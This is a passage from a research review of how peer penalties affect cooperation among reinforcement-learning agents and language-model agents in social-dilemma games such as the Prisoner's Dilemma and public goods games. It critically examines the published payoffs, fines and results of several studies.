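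Schmid and colleagues found the same circularity using α-Rank, a method that models a population of agents in which better-performing strategies replace weaker ones, and calculates how much time the population spends on each strategy. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the population spends all its time on defection. With penalties, it divides its time among several strategies, mostly those that name a move, and for every strategy there is another that can replace it.

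They suggest that learning settled on cooperation anyway because the agents explored less and less. A Q-learner that has stopped making random choices may never detect that another option has become better. This could keep two agents cooperating once they had started, but it doesn't explain why they would settle on cooperation rather than another point on the circle.

The full cooperation reported by round 500 is also incompatible with the published exploration schedule. Under that schedule, the share of random choices falls at a steady rate and would still be 87.5% at round 500. Half of random choices are cooperative, so even an agent that estimated cooperation to be the better option would cooperate only about 56% of the time. Perhaps exploration fell faster than the published schedule, or the plotted results leave out the random choices.

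If the schedule is correct, exploration fell late in training. An agent would try any particular combined action by chance about 21 times in the last 1,000 rounds, but only about three times in the last 400. This drop could protect cooperation at the end of training, but not in the thousands of rounds before.

The gradual way Q-learning updates its estimates may be part of the answer. Suppose both agents cooperate and name cooperation. The fines cancel and each earns 1 a round. Estimates include the value of future rounds, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the estimate for this choice climbs towards 10. An agent that defected would earn 3.5 that round, but if its estimate for that option is 5, one try raises it only to 6.5. The agent has to try it five times before the estimate overtakes 10, and its partner may have changed its behaviour by then.

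Mutual defection doesn't get this protection, because the pair earns nothing in total and so has no reward to raise the estimates. Without penalties, agents can still get stuck there, since switching to cooperation loses 0.5. With a fine of 2, an agent whose partner defects and names defection can earn 1.5 by cooperating and naming defection. The penalty may therefore move agents out of mutual defection, while slow learning keeps them in mutual cooperation. Schmid similarly suggests in the dissertation that it seems to be enough for learning if the game no longer has a single, inefficient equilibrium.

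This explanation is a conjecture. It could be tested by holding exploration at 5%, training for much longer and recording which moves the agents name. If cooperation lasts only because exploration falls, the pairs should eventually start to circle. The total payoff doesn't reveal the named moves, because two cooperators earn 2 between them whether neither, one or both are fined. It is also unclear how far the method's success extends beyond simple games. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on four games, and it scored below plain independent learners in three of them.

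### Groups of up to 128 agents

For larger groups, Schmid and colleagues used a public goods game from Barbosa and colleagues, whose paper *Emergence of cooperation* (2020) calls it an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma. With contributions of $P$, a multiplier of 2 and $k$ cooperators among $N$ agents, the payoffs are

$$r_C = \frac{2kP}{N} - P, \qquad r_D = \frac{2kP}{N}.$$

The agents play this game as a group and then pay or collect fines in their random pairs. Their learning rate is 0.008, lower than in the two-player games, and they can see what fraction of the group cooperated in the previous round.

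Schmid and colleagues tested groups of 32, 64 and 128, with three sizes of fine for each. Cooperation was low and unstable without penalties, but rose above 90% in every group size with them. Larger fines led to more cooperation.

The severity of these fines is hard to judge because the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper sets $P$ to 1, so by its formula, if all 128 agents cooperate, each earns 1 and the group earns 128. But the plotted total for that group reaches about 16,000, and the totals for 64 and 32 agents reach about 4,000 and 1,000. These figures are close to $N^2$, which is what the formula would give if each agent contributed $N$ instead of 1. The dissertation repeats both the formula and the plots.

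The two possibilities give very different comparisons between the fine and the temptation to defect:

| Agents | Gain from defecting if $P = 1$ | Gain from defecting if $P = N$ | Fines tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.94 | 30 | 20, 40, 70 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 62 | 50, 100, 160 |
| 128 | 0.98 | 126 | 60, 150, 300 |

If $P$ is 1, even the smallest fine is more than 20 times what an agent gains by defecting. If $P$ is $N$, the smallest fine in each row is less than that gain, so an agent would still gain by defecting even if every defector were fined and no cooperator was. The choice of fines seems sensible under the second reading, because some are smaller than the gain and others are larger. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the claim that cooperation rose above 90% in all settings, unless the claim leaves out the smallest fines. The paper's payoff rule also uses the absolute value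 of the penalty, so a reward of 2 and a fine of 2 would have had identical effects. The experiments found different results for rewards and fines, which is another sign that the program differed from the published rules.

### The agents that fined cooperators

Schmid and colleagues looked more closely at groups of 64 with a fine of 160, averaging the results over 25 runs. Early on, many agents defected and named defection. Soon about 50 agents were cooperating and naming defection, and this continued for the rest of training. Of the others, around ten cooperated and about four defected, but both groups named cooperation. Fines for defection became rare as defection declined, while fines for cooperation continued at a steady rate.

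This fits the first two steps of the circle in the two-player game, from defecting and naming defection to cooperating and naming defection. The next step would be for everybody to start naming cooperation, and only a minority did so. Random pairing and the approximate numbers above are enough to work out what that minority earned from fines:

| Agents | Own move | Move named | Average collected per round | Average paid per round | Net |
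|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | Cooperate | Defection | 10 | 36 | −25 |
| About 10 | Cooperate | Cooperation | 150 | 33 | +117 |
| About 4 | Defect | Cooperation | 152 | 127 | +25 |

The majority were paying the agents that fined them. One of the 50 could have collected about 140 more per round by naming cooperation, because nearly all its partners cooperated.

Cooperating was still worthwhile, because a partner was far more likely to have named defection than cooperation. An agent could expect to lose about 90 more in fines by defecting, which exceeds the gain from defecting on either reading of the stakes. But the majority who named defection had a strong reason to name cooperation instead, and if enough of them had switched, defection would have become the safer move.

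Falling exploration is a better explanation here than in the two-player games. At a learning rate of 0.008, trying an option once moves its estimate less than 1% of the way towards the result. Agents also keep separate estimates for each level of cooperation in the previous round, so what they learned when half the group cooperated didn't carry over to when nearly everyone did. If the results include random choices, cooperation can't have passed 90% under the published schedule until about round 3,200. After that, an agent would have tried each option by chance only about 13 times, or fewer if exploration fell faster than published. Training may have ended before most agents discovered that fining cooperators paid better.

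The group's total payoff doesn't show who gains or loses from the fines, because they cancel in the sum. If $P$ is 1 and there are about 60 cooperators, each cooperator gains roughly 0.9 from the public good. After losing 25 in fines, the typical agent would finish well below the zero it would get if everyone defected and nobody penalised. If $P$ is 64, a cooperator gains 56 from the public good and finishes about 31 ahead after fines. The uncertainty about the stakes therefore leaves open both how severe the fines were and whether most agents were better off with penalties.

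### Does it pay to penalise?

Schmid and colleagues also tested whether agents have a reason to use penalties by varying how many agents in a group of 16 could penalise, from none to all. Late in training, agents that could penalise earned more than those that couldn't, regardless of how many of each there were.

The result confirms that, as intended, nobody gains by giving up the ability to penalise. But it doesn't show that penalisers earned their advantage by fining defectors. An agent without the ability can be fined but can't collect fines, so it would fall behind even if its partners were fining cooperators.

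Once more than half of the 16 agents could penalise, adding more penalisers reduced the penalisers' returns, which began to recover only when there were around 12. Schmid and colleagues describe this range as a social dilemma in its own right, because each agent would want the ability to penalise even though its spread lowers the return to those who already have it. Returns may have fallen because each new penaliser left fewer agents who could be fined but couldn't fine anyone back. The overall return was highest when all 16 could penalise.

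### Allowing fines only for defection

The simplest fix is to stop agents from naming cooperation as the action to penalise. They would still have a reason to penalise, and if both name defection, cooperation becomes the better move once the fine exceeds 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma or 1 in the other two games, the same thresholds as under a standing rule.

The restriction matters even more if agents penalise after seeing what their partner did. An agent that can fine any move will then fine every move, because it collects 2 either way. Its partner loses 2 whether it cooperates or defects, so the fine doesn't affect the partner's choice, and two selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma go back to defecting. An agent that can fine only defection will do so whenever its partner defects, so the threat is credible even in a single encounter.

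A large transfer can still give a cooperator a reason to prefer that its partner defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 2, a cooperator gets 1 if its partner cooperates and 1.5 if its partner defects and pays the fine. It would therefore profit from misleading its partner into thinking that defection was safe, if it could. A fine between 0.5 and 1.5 deters defection without making the penaliser better off when its partner defects.

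## Do reinforcement learners learn to use costly penalties?

Reinforcement learners rarely keep giving up reward to penalise others when doing so brings them no direct benefit. When they have, their designers had usually rewarded them for penalising, given them a way to predict how others would respond, or made the decision for them.

### Fees now, benefits later

Suppose a Q-learner can pay a fee $c$ to penalise its partner after a defection. Let $V$ be the value it expects from the next round onwards. If it keeps no record of its own penalties, it ends up in the same state whether or not it penalises, so its two estimates approach

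$$Q(\text{penalise}) = -c + \gamma V, \qquad Q(\text{ignore}) = \gamma V.$$

Penalising always looks worse than not penalising by exactly $c$. If the penalties lead the partner to cooperate, $V$ rises in both estimates, so the learner earns more without linking the improvement to the penalties. This is an example of what AI researchers call "credit assignment", the general problem of working out which earlier action led to a later reward.

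Remembering whether it had just penalised its partner would help the learner only if the partner responded quickly, and a partner that is also learning responds slowly. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that looks only at current payoffs might value defecting at 1.5 and cooperating at 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each fine of 1 moves its estimate for defecting a fifth of the way towards 0.5, the payoff after the fine. The estimate falls to 1.3, 1.14, 1.01 and then 0.91, so the partner values cooperating more than defecting only after the fourth fine.

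At a fee of 0.3, four penalties cost 1.2. The penaliser then gains 1.5 in every round that the partner cooperates, so a single such round would more than recover the cost. But a learner that began with equal estimates for penalising and ignoring prefers ignoring after its first penalty, and from then on it penalises only by chance. A penaliser that did persist would also have to keep penalising later defections. If the partner defected again and went unpenalised once, its estimate for defecting would rise to 1.03 and it would go back to defecting.

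Random penalties do not encourage cooperation. Early in training, an agent chooses mostly at random, so if it can penalise either move, it penalises cooperation as often as defection. If its partner receives a fine of 1 in half of all rounds, the partner's average payoff falls to 1 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating. Defecting is still better by 0.5, and the partner cannot learn from the fines which move to avoid.

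Restricting penalties to defection removes that problem, but in this game a fine of 1 deters defection only if the partner expects to be fined more than half the times it defects. An agent that penalises one defection in twenty by chance lowers the payoff from defecting by only 0.05, to 1.45.

### Predicting how the target will change

In 2008, 't Hoen and colleagues gave learners an estimate of what their penalties do to others. Each agent's behaviour consists of two probabilities, one for cooperating and one for penalising a defection it observes. The agent adjusts the first in whichever direction raises its immediate reward. It adjusts the second with some foresight:

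1. It compares the target's estimated cooperation rate with the rate ten rounds earlier.
2. It extends that trend one round ahead, crediting penalising and not penalising in proportion to how often it did each.
3. It calculates what it would expect to earn if it penalised slightly more often, slightly less often or as often as before, and picks the best.

If $\mu_t$ is the target's cooperation rate at round $t$, and the agent took action $a$ in $n_a$ of the last ten rounds, its prediction for the next round is

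$$\mu_t + \frac{\mu_t - \mu_{t-10}}{10}\cdot\frac{n_a}{10}.$$

For example, if the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.55 while the agent penalised in eight out of ten rounds, the agent predicts a rate of 0.554 if it penalises again and 0.551 if it doesn't. This difference is small, but the fee for penalising slightly more often is also small.

The researchers first tested their ring, in which each agent watches only one other. Groups of up to 20 learned to cooperate almost fully. Cooperation declined gradually in larger groups but was still high among 256 agents. When each of the 256 could watch and penalise ten others, they reached full cooperation, although learning took longer and cooperation fell further at first. In a group of four, the agents initially penalised more than they needed to, then penalised less until cooperation began to fall. They ended up cooperating almost always and penalising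 about half of any defections.

With the prediction switched off, the same algorithm stopped penalising and the agents gradually began to defect. Both versions maximised the agent's own reward, so this is good evidence that ordinary learners don't penalise because they lack the prediction, and not only because they are selfish.

The forecast is crude, though. It credits any change in the target mostly to whichever action the agent took more often, even if the change had another cause. Every agent in the group also used the same algorithm. The fee for penalising was only 0.1, while the fine was large enough that a 20% chance of being fined made defection unprofitable. 't Hoen and colleagues report that agents effectively ignored penalties if the fee was too high and the fine too low.

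### Building in a motive

Most other work before 2025 gave learners a more immediate reason to penalise. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) placed independent learners in a world of apples that grew back more slowly where few were left. Each agent could fire a "time-out" beam that temporarily removed another from play. The learners came to use the beam, and harvesting became more sustainable as they excluded one another. They didn't need to anticipate a change in anyone's behaviour, because removing a rival left more apples for the agent that fired.

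In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) changed the reward so that some agents lost reward whenever others were earning more than they were. Fining a neighbour that took too many apples benefited these agents immediately, because it narrowed the gap. They fined over-harvesters, and harvesting became more sustainable.

An agent of this kind has to know everyone else's rewards. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a drawback, because a company may want to keep its agents' rewards private and people can't publish theirs. People can still penalize an agent without sharing rewards, for example by honking at somebody else's self-driving car.

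Another obstacle is lack of practice at enforcement. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), twelve agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind that harmed them only after a delay. A rule against eating it, which the agents themselves enforced, helped them learn to avoid it. Adding a rule against a harmless berry raised the group's earnings further. Breaches of this extra rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, and agents learned to comply only once others had learned to enforce.

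Dasgupta and Musolesi add that the pointless rule reduced the number of unjustified penalties. They also point out that the berries were plentiful, so an agent's interests didn't conflict with the group's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how agents learn to enforce a rule than about whether they'd give up reward to enforce one in a social dilemma.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn what to penalise from examples instead of following a ready-made rule. They can see every penalty that anyone imposes and what the penaliser saw just before. Each agent uses these examples to train a neural network classifier to predict whether the group would penalise a given behaviour. The agent earns a bonus for penalising behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would penalise, and loses twice as much for penalising any other behaviour.

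They tested the method in two games. In one, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of the total. The group does best by settling on a single colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. An agent hit by the penalty beam freezes for 25 steps, and one hit again soon afterwards loses 10 points and is out of play for another 25 steps.

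Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from penalties. The number of penalties stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from changing which behaviour the agents penalised. Ordinary learners also benefited from firing the beam because it kept rivals away from food.

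A bonus for agreeing with the group can entrench whatever the group happened to penalise early on. For example, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green. The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning after the early part of training, because when it kept learning, earnings rose sharply and then fell back. Once the agents had nearly stopped free-riding, the classifier had no fresh examples of it and so may have stopped classifying it as an offence.

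Agents that learned only from penalties they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents that could see every penalty. An agent witnesses relatively few penalties, which makes the group's norm harder to learn.

### Paying for the right penalties

Dasgupta and Musolesi test most directly whether learners penalise others when doing so lowers their own reward and when it raises it. In each episode, five agents pair up, play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and decide after each round whether to penalise. Direct penalties come from an agent's partner, and third-party penalties come from agents outside the pair. In some populations, agents also choose their partners by reputation, which rises by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for penalising a defector, and falls by 1 for defecting and by 3 for penalising a cooperator.

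The agents are deep Q-learners, which use neural networks to estimate Q-values, and they have a separate network for each kind of decision. The researchers ran every combination 20 times for 2,000 episodes.

When one player penalises another, the penaliser loses 10 and the target loses 3. If the target defected, the penaliser also receives a reward from outside the game, which is 7 in one version and 12 in the other.

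| | Penaliser | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise a defector, reward of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Penalise a defector, reward of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Penalise a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

When penalising a defector lowered an agent's reward by a net 3, every population stopped penalising and ended in defection. Choosing partners by reputation didn't help, even though penalising a defector improved an agent's reputation. This counts against the idea that a better reputation makes up for the lost reward, at least for learners like these. One reason may be that the extra partners a good reputation attracts are of little benefit while most of them defect.

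When penalising a defector earned a net 2, every population learned to cooperate most of the time. They differed in how much they cooperated and how much they earned:

| Who could penalise | Cooperation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | lowest, but about 90% when agents chose partners | highest |
| Outsiders | higher | lower |
| Both | highest, and reached soonest | lowest |

The more cooperative populations earned less because they kept penalising cooperators. Each such mistake lowers the population's payoff by 13, while penalising a defector lowers it by 1. A population with both kinds of penalty has twice as many chances to make this mistake.

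In populations with direct penalties, agents often penalised cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. But with so many defectors, they soon learned that penalising defectors was profitable. Cooperation rose quickly around episode 350, and by the end agents had stopped penalising cooperators altogether. With third-party penalties, cooperation spread so early that agents may have met too few defectors to learn properly whom to penalise. Köster and colleagues' pointless rule addressed the same lack of practice.

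Direct penalties also partly undermined themselves. As defectors became rare, agents had fewer opportunities to profit by penalising them, and with fewer penalties some agents could go on defecting. In populations where agents couldn't choose their partners, this led to small cycles in which defection rose, penalties increased and defection fell again.

Cooperation also depended on what agents knew when deciding whether to penalise. It emerged when they saw only what the two players had just done, but defection was widespread when they also saw reputations, whether penalties were direct or third-party. A penalty based on an agent's record can fall just after the agent has cooperated, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which action to avoid.

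These successes depend on a subsidy. The target loses 3 but the penaliser receives 12, so someone outside the game has to supply the difference and decide which penalties to reward. This is close to letting agents fine only defection and keep the fines, and it works for the same reason. The learners failed in every version where penalties were costly to the penaliser, so the experiment doesn't show them overcoming second-order free-riding in that case.

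### Penalising by formula

Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, or APC, is a method that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2026. APC agents learn how to play the game, but a formula decides when they penalise and how severely. The method works as follows:

1. *Identify defection.* Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most, given what it can see and what everyone else is doing. The network assigns a probability to every action, and training pushes the probabilities up for actions that lower the agent's own payoff. If there are $k$ possible actions, any action with a probability above $1/k$ counts as a defection. The agent then stops training this network and starts learning how to play.
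2. *Decide whether to penalise.* The agent begins by penalising every defection. It divides play into periods and checks whether each target defected less than before. The probability of a penalty is 1 minus the share of past periods in which penalties appeared not to work, so three failures in ten periods would reduce it to 0.7. A very low rate of defection never counts as a failure.
3. *Set the strength.* The most harmful action draws a penalty of strength 1, and other defections draw weaker ones in proportion to the probabilities from step 1.
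4. *Adjust the payoffs.* If $w_{ij}$ is the strength with which agent $i$ penalises agent $j$, or zero if it doesn't, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i^{\text{total}} = r_i - c\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} - f\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}.$$

The agent learns its moves by trying to maximise this total. The fees reduce the total, but the agent can't learn to stop penalising to avoid them, because penalising isn't one of the actions it chooses. Its willingness to accept the fees is built in, much like that of an agent following the standing rule described earlier in this report, except that an agent following that rule stops penalising when penalties don't work. In games where an agent can penalise only those it can see, it could in principle avoid fees by staying away from defectors.

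Step 1 also defines defection as an action that hurts the agent judging it, whether or not it hurts the group. In the games that Tang and colleagues chose, harm to the judging agent and harm to the group mostly coincide. But an agent could judge its neighbour a defector for taking a berry it wanted, even if the group lost nothing.

### How large a fine does the formula need?

Tang and colleagues derive a threshold for a repeated public goods game with five agents. Each can contribute 1, and the pot triples before the agents share it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so withholding it gains 0.4. If all four other agents fine a defector, contributing is better when

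$$4f > 0.4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f > 0.1.$$

The fee drops out, as it did under a standing rule.

In the simulations, agents cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or more for every fee tested, up to 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they did so only if the fee was 0.4 or less. The fee therefore mattered, contrary to the derivation. Tang and colleagues suggest that a high fee makes it harder to learn to cooperate when the fine is weak. This is likely because fees rise and fall with other agents' behaviour, which makes an agent's payoffs noisier and the small advantage of cooperating harder to detect.

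The derivation also assumes that the other four agents always penalise at full strength. If each penalised only half the time, the threshold would double to 0.2. A group that kept defecting while learning could weaken its own deterrent this way, because APC agents penalise less often after apparent failures.

### Four games and seven rivals

Tang and colleagues also tested APC in four games in which agents move around a grid. They set the fee equal to the fine in each game.

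| Game | Agents | The dilemma | Fee and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking one of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 and costs the one that clears it 4 | 2.1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | A stag is worth 10, shared, but takes at least two hunters; a hare is worth 1 to a lone hunter | 0.4 |
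| Foraging | 12 | Some agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently lowers the value of common berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 |

APC agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, clear the snow, hunt stags and avoid the forbidden berries. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment with people, penalties failed to sustain contributions when the fee for penalising equalled the fine. APC agents don't face this difficulty, because they can't decide that the fee is too high.

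The published scores count what agents earn from the game but leave out fees and fines. This omission makes little difference once agents have learned to cooperate, because there is little to penalise. It could have a considerable effect on scores during training, since each full-strength penalty in the Snowdrift game removes 4.2 points from the group.

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers tested one version with an untrained defection predictor and another with the penalty probability fixed at 1.

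| Group's score | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Penalty probability fixed at 1 | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

With the untrained predictor, agents still penalised one another, but their penalties had little to do with who had caused harm. The score in the Coin Game fell to almost zero, as we'd expect from two agents that take every coin they can, because each coin earns 1 and half of them take 2 from the partner. These results support the earlier point that targets learn very little from badly aimed penalties.

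Adjusting the penalty probability barely changed the scores. When every agent in the group uses APC, they all learn to avoid penalties, so little is left to adjust. The adjustment is useful against an opponent that never changes. When the opponent always defected, APC agents gradually stopped wasting fees on penalties, while agents with the probability fixed at 1 kept paying them.

The method can also adjust the penalty to the severity of the offence. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, agents that contributed nothing received a penalty of strength 1, while agents at two levels of small contribution received penalties of 0.79 and 0.70.

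Tang and colleagues compared APC with seven other methods over five training runs each. Plain independent learners that could penalise others failed to use the penalty effectively in any of the four games. In the Coin Game, for instance, they kept taking each other's coins. Agents using LOLA, which accounts for how other agents learn, partly learned to leave their partner's coins alone and learned to clear the snow, though more slowly than APC agents. This is consistent with the 2008 results, although the comparison doesn't show whether the LOLA agents did this by penalising.

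The transfer method from Schmid and colleagues scored below plain independent learning in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the rewards for penalising, which they say distracted agents from the game. This is plausible because the method rewards an agent for correctly naming any move, harmful or not. A version of the classifier method had a similar problem in the Coin Game, where both agents came to penalise every action and never learned to collect coins.

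Another rival method also did poorly, which is harder to explain. Each agent had a separate network for deciding whom to penalise, and both of its networks learned to maximise the whole group's reward, so the agents should have had no motive to free-ride. Learning when to penalise may be difficult even without selfishness, or something about the training or settings may have hurt the method's performance.

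APC's developers ran the comparison and chose the games, so the results deserve some caution. The transfer method came from experiments with small payoff tables and may need different fines in games that last many steps. An independent comparison that tuned the settings of every method would be more convincing.

### Automatic penalties and the fee

Designers can have the environment impose the fines, so that agents don't need a motive to punish. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *LMFPPO-UBP*, using a public goods game on a grid of 40,000 agents. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five and contributes either 1 to every group or nothing. A defector loses 0.5 for each of its four neighbours that cooperates, and no agent gives up any of its own payoff to punish.

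If contributions are multiplied by $r$, an agent that contributes to all five groups gives up 5 and gets back $r$. Without fines, it gains by contributing only if $r$ is above 5. With fines, an agent with four cooperating neighbours also loses 2 if it defects, so it gains by contributing once $r$ is above 3. Agents in this design never have to learn to penalise, but the design works only if some authority can observe defection and take payoff away.

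Automatic penalties can still fail even if agents pay the fees. They sometimes failed in Zhao and colleagues' study, where learners could escape the fees by defecting. Learners couldn't do this in Tang and colleagues' public goods game, because defectors paid fees too.

What the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study had learned earlier also had a lasting effect on their behaviour. With the fine set at 1, the researchers gradually raised the fee from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again. Over part of that range, cooperation at a given fee depended on whether the fee was rising or falling. The agents' estimates from a run where cooperation eventually spread may explain this. Those agents learned to cooperate if their neighbourhood, including themselves, contained at least two cooperators and to defect otherwise, so established clusters of cooperators could hold together. A designer might therefore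 get more cooperation by training agents with a low fee and raising it later than by starting with the full fee.

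## Do language-model agents penalise free-riders?

Some language-model agents pay to fine others without being told to, but they don't reliably direct those fines at free-riders. In the one experiment below that compared the same game with and without peer penalties, agents contributed slightly less when penalties were available.

### A game described in text

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, gets a written description of the game instead of learning each action's payoff by trial and error. The fine appears only as a number in this prompt, which also contains the rules, the results of earlier rounds and a request for a decision, such as how many tokens to contribute.

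Researchers usually keep the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed during the game, so an agent can adapt only by using the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. This changes the credit-assignment problem, because a fine doesn't automatically make the fined action less likely, as it does for a Q-learner. The fine affects the agent's later actions only if the model uses that record. But a model trained on text about public goods experiments might predict that fines deter free-riding before anyone has paid one.

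The language model's goal is also less certain than that of a Q-learner, which is designed to maximise reward. A prompt may describe the tokens without including an instruction to collect as many as possible, so the backward-induction argument against paying for penalties may not apply to the language model.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied costly punishment among language-model agents in a donor game, in which agents decide how much to give to one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence that repeated interaction, combined with selection between generations of agents, can produce social norms.

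### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether models would choose to live with penalties at all. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without. An agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and each group's pot grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group had 20 more tokens to keep or spend. Each token they spent could raise another member's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3. (Going by the sample history in the prompts, agents in the other group got the extra 20 tokens too, but could only keep them.)

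The researchers ran the game five times with most models, but only once each with o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting. The last five rows of the table list reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round | Implied loss to fines and fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
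| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

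The last column is calculated from the published averages. Without punishment, an agent would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so any shortfall must come from punishment, which removes 4 tokens for each one spent.

Every model rewarded others more often than it punished them. In the human experiment that inspired the design (Gürerk and colleagues, 2006), players punished 1.66 times for every reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this difference raises doubts about whether the models understand deterrence. However, none of the four conventional models ever free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer, so agents in those groups had no free-riders to punish. They still wasted tokens on fines. Llama agents gained about 11 tokens a round from contributing and lost more than 4 of them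 to punishment. GPT-4o agents contributed less but hardly ever punished, and they earned the most. The averages don't show whom the agents fined.

The reasoning models contributed less than the conventional ones. o1-mini free-rode in 69% of its choices, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. One explanation it generated was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. An agent could free-ride without being fined by joining that group.

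But at its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly kept contributing around 10 tokens and rarely free-rode, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" doesn't hold for all of them. o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, although it was run only once at the high setting and free-rode in 30% of its choices in that run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other features of that company's training.

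Reducing the fine from 3 to 1 made little difference in single-run checks, leaving Llama's average contribution at 18.8 and o1-mini's at 6.1. Llama's contributions should have fallen if fear of fines had been sustaining them. It's hard to tell what did sustain them, because the researchers didn't run a version in which nobody could use sanctions.

### The same game with and without penalties

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a single-author working draft, compares public goods games with and without penalties. It tests six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of the model played together for ten rounds, with 24 groups in each condition. In the version with penalties, each agent saw the others' contributions and could assign up to ten points to each of them. Each point reduced the assigning agent's payoff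 by 1 and the recipient's by 3.

| Parameters | Final contribution without penalties | Final contribution with penalties | Change | Extra penalty received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
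| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

In the human data that Teo used for comparison, penalties raised final contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The models couldn't have matched that increase at most sizes, because they already contributed so much without penalties. At 7 billion parameters, even contributing everything would have added only 4.4 tokens. But contributions fell at every size, even though they had room to rise.

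At three model sizes, agents that contributed more received more penalties. Revenge for earlier fines, which sometimes leads people to penalise cooperators, doesn't seem to explain this, since the penalties an agent received in one round were almost uncorrelated with those it imposed in the next. Teo suggests that the models picked out the most conspicuous contributor from the start. The first-round results support this at 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the first penalties fell more heavily on low contributors. The 32-billion-parameter model also penalised low contributors more, as a designer would want.

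Teo considers these targeting results a secondary observation that needs replication, because their direction changed with model size and they varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. The published amount of punishment is also a lower bound, because the agents replied in free text and the program that converted their replies into numbers recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number. Teo thinks the missing answers had little effect on the targeting results, but they may have affected the game itself, since no agent would have paid a fine that the program missed.

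A more basic problem with treating this as a test of deterrence is that the contribution prompts printed in the paper don't mention penalties. Unless the agents got some other notice, they had no warning before the first round that anyone could fine them, and afterwards they might have had to infer it from their lower earnings.

The models may not have been good at making such inferences. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that each model plays at a level that depends on the type of game and keeps to it without revising its view of the other players. In the version without penalties, the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, while people's fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model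 nearly always contributed its usual amount. An agent that responds so little to the course of the game is unlikely to change its behaviour when fined.

### Telling agents to penalise

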